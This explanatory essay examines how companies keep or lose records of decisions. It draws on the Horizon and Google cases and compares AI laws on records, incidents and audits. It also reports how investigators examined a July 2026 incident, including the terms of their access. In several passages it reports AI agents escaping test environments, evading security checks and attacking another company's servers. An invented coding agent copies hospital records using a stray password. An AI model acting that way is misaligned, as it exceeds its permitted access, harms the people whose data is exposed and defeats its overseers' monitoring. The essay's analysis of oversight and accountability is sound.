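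Fujitsu kept much worse records of what its own staff did. A permission called APPSUP let support engineers do almost anything to branch data. According to Fujitsu's internal documents, the support team was not supposed to have it, but the whole team did for many years. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day according to the Post Office's expert. Fujitsu had no logs of such access from before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when people logged on and off. Staff were supposed to fill in forms for changes to branch data, but they completed a fair number of them after making the change, and in many cases the person who raised a form also monitored the change.

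Subpostmasters took the blame for faults in Horizon. Fujitsu investigated faults in its own system, and Fraser found that it regularly recorded user error unless somebody ruled that out to its satisfaction. Some incident tickets concluded that the user could not be at fault, but staff still closed them with a misleading code. An investigator who counted only the codes would have thought Horizon was reliable and missed an employee's 2006 comment in the tickets that a problem had "been around for years".

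Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes him as saying he is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. But most of his findings about who was responsible are still to come. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* reports that he was still completing the other five volumes in July 2026. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

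### Google's deleted chats

Horizon's incident tickets survived for a judge to read, but many candid messages at Google did not. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store. In American courts, a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant evidence. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* documents a hearing in which Judge James Donato remarked that Google sent its employees notices about this duty but let each of them decide whether to preserve their chats.

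Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rules do not demand perfection. It also argued that Epic had not explained why the deleted chats would contain anything that wasn't in the emails, contracts and presentations Google had handed over. The second argument is weak because nobody can check what was in a deleted chat, and people may choose chat for things they don't want in an email.

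After an evidentiary hearing, the court found that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant and substantive messages. Its later order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) restates that finding and describes "even more troubling" evidence from the trial that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure.

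In a separate case about Google's search engine, the Justice Department accused the company of destroying chats every 24 hours for nearly four years. Google called the charge unfounded and pointed out that it had produced over 4 million documents in that case alone, Legal Dive reported. Producing many documents is a weak defence if the missing ones are those in which people wrote what they thought.

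### What a missing record proves

American federal courts treat careless and deliberate loss of electronic evidence differently. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses such evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is necessary to repair that harm. But the party must have meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before the judge may tell jurors to presume it was unfavourable to that party.

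Donato told the jurors in Epic's case that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. They found for Epic. In the search case, another judge ruled against Google in 2024 but declined to penalise it over the chats.

Fraser drew a narrower inference about Horizon. Neither side's expert could say with confidence how often Fujitsu's staff had used their power to alter branch accounts, because Fujitsu's records were so poor. Fraser treated the lack of a clear answer to such a simple question as further evidence that Fujitsu's controls were inadequate, but he did not assume that the missing records would have shown any particular misconduct.

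An investigator at an AI developer can reason the same way. Suppose the product manager's private messages from the week of 14 March are gone. If the company's chat software has for years deleted all messages after 30 days, the investigator can criticise the policy, but she has learned little about the product manager. If somebody turned on deletion the morning after the break-in, she can reasonably suspect that the messages were damaging, and she should find out who changed the setting.

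She should also be careful about whom the inference counts against. If the company deleted the messages without the product manager's knowledge, the company should bear the suspicion. The product manager may have lost her only proof that she asked the engineer to show the password question less often, not to remove it.

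## What AI laws require developers to keep and show

A company's duty to preserve evidence often begins only when it expects a lawsuit, and by then its chat software may have deleted relevant messages. A law could require AI developers to record serious decisions from the start, but the laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't. They require developers to publish safety policies and report disasters, while leaving them largely free to choose which internal documents to keep.

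### The laws side by side

California acted first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text in full. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

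New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the amending text, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly outside audits of these developers. In September, California passed two laws about the auditors, *SB 813* (text from GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (legislature's summary from CalMatters, 2026).

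The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show they meet those rules by signing a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter contains most of the detail about records.

The table gives the position in October 2026.

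| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Criteria for auditors due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Much the same as California | AI auditors | Providers of models with systemic risk |
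| Named roles | None | Three contact persons | Three contact persons; auditor assesses how the company designates senior staff | Auditor signs a statement with each report | Code: company allocates responsibilities at every level |
| Records and retention | Text redacted from published documents, 5 years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report for deployment plus 5 years | SB 813: text redacted from auditors' yearly reports, 5 years | Code: model documentation, 10 years after release; also key risk decisions |
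| Who may demand records | No express power | No express power, but the state office can add reporting rules | Auditor; officials may request the redacted audit report | State agency can investigate registered auditors | AI Office |
| What is public | Framework, and a report with each release | The same, plus a list of developers | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Criteria and register of auditors | Code: summaries, where needed to manage risk |
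| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | None | "Without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | AB 1405: removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

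### Policies and evidence

Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. These include how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and the internal governance that makes staff follow the framework. An investigator can use the framework as a standard for what the company was supposed to do, but would need other records to find out what anyone actually did.

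SB 53's only retention rule covers text that a company redacts from documents it has to publish. If the developer in our invented coding-agent example publishes a summary of its tests and redacts a sentence about old passwords, it must keep that sentence for five years. The security engineer's objection never appeared in a published document, so SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep it.

Officials may be unable to read the redacted text, because neither California nor New York gives them an express right to do so. The first version of New York's act would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

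Large developers have an indirect duty to keep records, because all three states legally require them to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI, for example, promises to document its safety advisers' decisions and reasoning. If that promise is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, losing the documents could cost the company up to $1 million.

This gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the promises a developer makes about records in its framework, and the developer can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

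The ban on false statements gives large developers another reason to keep evidence. They must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, but they have a defence if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claims to review every model before internal use would be wise to keep the reviews, since it might have to show that it had grounds for the claim. It could also protect itself by making very few claims about how it follows its framework.

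The European Code comes closest to requiring decision records. Companies that sign it agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and, on request, to show them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Their report on each model must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead.

But signatories don't have to keep the decisions in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks. An official who receives such a compilation should check the date of every document in it. The Code also binds only those who sign, and Meta refused to in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

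### Who approved the internal use?

In the invented case, the head of engineering let staff run the coding agent on company systems in December, three months before any customer could buy it. Suppose an official hears about this and wants to know who approved it.

In California, she would start with the framework. It may assign the decision to a particular job title, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their main risk decisions, but SB 53 doesn't require that. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so the company could decide that a trial with 200 engineers was too small to count.

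A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, a different schedule needs officials' agreement.

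These summaries are confidential, which should let companies be fairly frank. But they concern the risk, and a company can describe a risk without saying who accepted it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 doesn't specify what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally.

An employee might identify who was responsible. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. These staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who works on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

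Large developers must also let these safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it has done about it. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its directors and officers, but no report goes to a director or officer accused in it. This could leave a useful record. If the head of engineering approved the agent despite such a warning, the board would have trouble claiming that it never heard about the problem.

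If the attorney general sued the company for a violation, she could presumably obtain the record of the approval through the court. But she first needs a reason to sue, and that record may be the evidence that would give her one.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names three contacts, including one who receives officials' questions but may have had no part in any safety decision. An early State Senate version of the bill would have required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", but the final act does not. Even naming the person in charge of compliance wouldn't necessarily have shown who approved a particular model, because someone else may have made that decision. MultiState notes that the final act also lacks the audit requirement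 and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could probably find out who was responsible. The company must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor must check whether the company followed its framework and assess its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", which would probably involve looking at a few approvals.

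It is less certain that the auditor can pass the name to an official. The company sends the state a redacted copy of her report, and the redactions still apply when officials ask for access. The company can also forbid her to copy documents or take notes. A name is unlikely to be a trade secret, so the company might struggle to justify redacting it, but the auditor may not include it in her report at all.

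The Illinois text is also inconsistent. It exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some. A company must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and a model counts as deployed only when outsiders can use it. If a company never releases its model, it is unclear when the five years would start.

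In all three states, the official might obtain the name through a lawsuit, an auditor or an employee, but the company doesn't have to report it. A small fix would be to have the quarterly summary state who approved each extensive internal use, when, and on what evidence. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may be able to require this without new legislation, because it can adopt rules on additional reporting.

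Charnock and colleagues list sample disclosures that a regulator could borrow. They include the tasks that internal models perform, how long the models work without human steering, which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. The list doesn't include who approved the deployment, so the regulator would have to add that.

### Whether European rules reach an unreleased model

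The European rules seem better suited to the official's question because the AI Office can ask a signatory of the Code about its key decisions. But the rules may not apply to an unreleased model.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty begins only when a company places the model on the market. OpenAI attributed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model that it had never released.

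Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the use does not affect people's rights.

The AI Office could use those conditions to argue that the law covers an unreleased model. A company that uses such a model to write and test its commercial software may find it hard to claim that the work isn't essential to its products. A model that breaks into another company's servers may also affect the rights of people whose data is stored there. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles of a law, so a court could still rule in the company's favour under Article 2(8).

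The argument also applies only to the model that stayed inside the company. OpenAI called the research model the primary driver of the attack, so other models may have taken part. If one of them was a released model, its provider might still have to report the incident. The Code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires a report on a released model to describe its use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office could therefore learn that a released model helped build an unreleased one, but it would learn little about the unreleased model itself.

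The Next Web is probably right that there is a gap, but it does not exempt all internal models. The gap is widest for a model that a company uses only for research and never sells. This matters because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate their own research.

The American laws avoid this difficulty by defining a frontier developer by what it trains. They cover a sufficiently large model as soon as training begins, even if no one outside the developer ever uses it. Only the requirement to publish a transparency report depends on the model's release.

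### Which incidents count

The state laws have a different weakness, which is that very few incidents qualify. In all three states, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
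3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The three states' AI laws would probably not require the company to report the invented hospital break-in. The agent copied patient records, but nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. Laws on medical privacy and data breaches might well require a report, however.

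The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The Next Web mentions an independent assessment which found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, which might fit the fourth definition. But OpenAI would first have to decide whether the agents had deceived it, whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides that the incident doesn't qualify, officials may never see its reasoning.

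The European definition is wider and includes serious harm to a person's health, property or fundamental rights, so the theft of patient records from a European hospital might qualify. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must also keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

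The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York has a similar rule.

This could matter a lot in a case like the January incident, when an engineer filed the agent's use of a stray password as a bug. If the incident had been serious enough to report, the company might have argued in California that it hadn't discovered the incident until someone classified it correctly. That argument would be weaker in New York and Illinois, because the engineer already knew the facts. An investigator would still need the original, dated bug report to prove what the engineer knew and when.

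### California's rules for auditors

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its published framework. California's two September laws prepare for such checks but don't require them.

Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer therefore has some reason to pay for an audit, and a plaintiff can still try to show that the auditor missed something.

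AB 1405 is stricter, but only towards auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling certain AI audits in California. Auditors must give the company they audit a signed and dated statement that they followed the law, and they may not negotiate for a job with that company during the audit. The public can report misconduct.

An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have required the agency to keep certain reports for as long as an auditor remained enrolled, plus ten years. This requirement no longer appears in the summary of the final law. That is unfortunate because a flawed audit may be discovered only after a disaster, when the company may have a motive to get rid of its copy.

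Illinois will require AI audits from 2028, and California seems to be preparing for compulsory ones. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which looks a little early given the Illinois date.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. It is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

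The original version of New York's RAISE Act allowed higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a persistent offender could pay more in total, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that fails to keep a promise in its framework for a year might have committed one violation or many.

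Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so if the attorney general doesn't, an injured customer can't sue under the AI law instead. The company pays the penalties, whoever made the decision. Under New York's act, a developer may still argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm, which makes records of who did what more important.

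There has been little time for enforcement. The New York and Illinois acts aren't yet in force, and the EU has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026. Officials who responded to the Hugging Face attack used general legal powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena, according to The Next Web. Such demands can't supply anything that OpenAI had already deleted or never wrote down.

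### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord could still improve accountability inside a company, because a board committee that receives an auditor's findings could question the chief executive and ask the full board to act. That depends on the committee seeing records of the underlying decisions instead of a slide marked "Safety review complete". The accord gives outside officials no legal right to those records, and a company that dislikes the auditor's questions can withdraw.

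### The draft federal bill

A federal law could override many of the states' requirements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants more public pressure on AI companies, has criticised a draft bill that he says Anthropic circulated privately. By his account, the bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. That would displace most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's SB 53 already ceases to apply wherever federal law overrides it.

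In exchange, the federal government would gain the power to halt the training of a dangerous model, although Wiblin thinks this power would be very hard to use. The commerce secretary would have to personally sign a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would need to prove that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the government's view. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it.

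The draft also lists halting a model among the powers that states would lose. Wiblin notes that this clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep that power. He suspects a drafting error, since the clause otherwise has no purpose.

Wiblin understands why Anthropic might want strict limits. Some members of the Trump administration have been hostile to the company, and they could use a broad power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. But he objects that the draft removes the states as an alternative. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one unwilling commerce secretary couldn't block every case. This seems a sensible compromise, because the judge would still protect companies from weak or vindictive claims.

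Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Chief executive Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies can shut their models down. As he understands it, the company has not offered to let states halt training or deployment themselves.

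The commerce secretary would need a company's internal test results, warnings and approvals to explain how and when a particular model could cause a catastrophe. If Congress abolished state reporting and audit requirements without creating federal ones, the secretary might never learn enough to bring a case.

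## How outsiders obtain internal records

AI laws give officials only a few ways to see how a developer reached a decision, and give researchers, customers and journalists even fewer. Outsiders mostly find out when the company invites researchers in or hires a law firm to investigate, when somebody sues it, or when an employee tells them.

| | Invited researchers | Commissioned inquiry | Courts | Employees |
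|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | The company, after negotiation | The company's board | Whoever sues, within limits a judge sets | The employee, who knows only part of the story |
| What they can compel | Nothing | Cooperation from current staff, if the board orders it | Documents and sworn testimony, unless privileged | Nothing |
| Who may publish | The researchers, after any redactions | The company | Anyone, once the evidence is in open court | The employee, who risks dismissal or a lawsuit |
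| How long it takes | Weeks or months | Months | Often years | Anything from a day to never |

### The terms for investigating the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the investigators' findings.

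OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the shorter period as the scope. OpenAI's teams had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*), but the agreement excluded those incidents and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

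The researchers' seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. None of the seven concerned a decision by a person at OpenAI. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, so the researchers had no mandate to find out who approved the experiment or who should have been watching it.

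On their first visit, which lasted two days, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. After they reported that their data might be incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

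To check the transcripts for gaps, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, although pieces of many transcripts were missing. OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to contradict that.

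Six days was far too short to read it all, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the researchers could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they stated that it had not. This is a clever safeguard because readers who can't see the redacted material still learn whether the people who saw it thought it mattered. The terms were also better than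 those of a month earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

The researchers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction choices were affected by knowing that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who hopes to be invited back is in a weaker position than one with a subpoena.

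OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it and had no mandate to check it, so their work is not an independent check on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents.

METR had wanted a deeper kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to:

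- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's staff got interviews and most of the transcripts, but how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

Even METR's longer list is mainly about models. If a training run turned out to have rewarded the agents for cheating, someone investigating a governance failure would still have to ask who approved the run and what they knew. An agreement for the next incident should include those questions from the start, because a company is unlikely to add them once it knows what the answers would reveal.

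### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators an employee's access, then agreed to rather different terms.

Anthropic made its arrangement with METR public on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give the main terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed terms available are for Apollo Research, which will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

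| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them, but excludes some subjects, such as model architecture | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and assessors must involve it before a substantive talk with anyone else |
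| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| What the company may redact | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Can evaluators discuss redactions? | Yes, and they can dispute them | Yes, and they can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

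OpenAI's other agreements are narrower or less clear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish too. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

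Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors, but thinks it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. That seems right, because assessors have to ask before talking to anyone outside the approved list, while few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues.

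The approved list matters a good deal for finding out who was responsible. In the invented coding-agent case, the most useful witness was a security engineer whose objection the chief operating officer overrode. A company that chose the witnesses might, in good faith, offer the testing lead instead because he ran the tests.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This restriction is reasonable because employees misremember things and repeat gossip. But if a manager dismissed a warning over the phone, the employee's word may be the only evidence, and OpenAI has a strong incentive not to attest to it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

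Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less for a finding about who approved a release, because there is nothing to fix.

Anthropic's terms are better for an investigator, but they apply only to METR. UA.News reports that Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and that those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So when Anthropic announces that outsiders have examined a model, it matters which tier they were in.

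### WilmerHale's review of the Altman dismissal

A company can also pay a law firm to investigate. OpenAI did this after its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned within days, most of the directors who had removed him left, and the new board hired WilmerHale to review what had happened. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, supervised the review.

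WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, less than four months after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but none of the underlying evidence. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

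In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Taylor, by then the chair, replied that WilmerHale had concluded safety was not the reason for Altman's removal.

Both accounts could be true. A director might consider a product safe and still object to being misled about how the company checks it. Misleading a director in this way would be the kind of governance failure an investigator wants to know about. A one-line finding about "product safety" can't show whether it happened, but the interviews and documents might.

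A commissioned inquiry can be thorough, because the board can order staff to cooperate and the lawyers can read confidential advice that no outsider would see. But the client sets the questions and decides what to publish, and the law firm has a duty of confidentiality, so it can't easily correct a summary that flatters the company. Before the inquiry starts, when the promise is much easier to make, a board that wants people to believe the result could promise to publish the findings of fact and the name of whoever made each important decision.

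### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Some of the missing evidence emerged because Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery.

In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some second-hand claims with the people involved. He had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

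OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review did not mention the memo. The memo shows what information some directors had been given when they voted and where it came from, and an investigator needs both to judge their decision. It doesn't prove that Altman lied, and Sutskever's admissions about his sources weaken it.

The case gave the public sworn testimony about the events of November 2023, but no court decided who had behaved badly, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed. Sutskever testified nearly two years after Altman's dismissal, and Musk's lawyers asked the questions that suited their own case. Much of what parties obtain in discovery also never becomes public, because judges often allow companies to label it confidential.

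Public authorities can use discovery too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers should be able to demand the approvals and internal warnings that California's AI law doesn't expressly let officials see.

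### What shareholders can inspect

OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect some of a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing that there is a credible basis to suspect. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask a court to order the inspection without first suing over the wrongdoing.

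Since Delaware amended its law in March 2025, shareholders' right to inspect company records mainly covers formal records, including board and committee minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. A shareholder who wants more has to show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are essential. The company can also insist on confidentiality.

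If the developer of the coding agent had been a Delaware company, a shareholder could probably have obtained the board committee's minutes and the "Safety review complete" slide. She would have had great difficulty getting the security engineer's objection, because it never reached the board. Shareholders can therefore obtain fewer records from a company that reports little to its directors.

Even sparse records can be useful. After a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder used this right to obtain board records and found no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let him sue the directors, partly because the minutes lacked such discussion. A year of AI company minutes with no discussion of safety incidents might support a similar claim.

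Directors have a much broader right and can inspect any records reasonably related to their position. A committee member who saw that slide could therefore have asked for the full safety report the same day, without a lawyer or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

### The limits of legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, and a related rule protects material people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. These protections can limit what courts, shareholders and invited researchers see.

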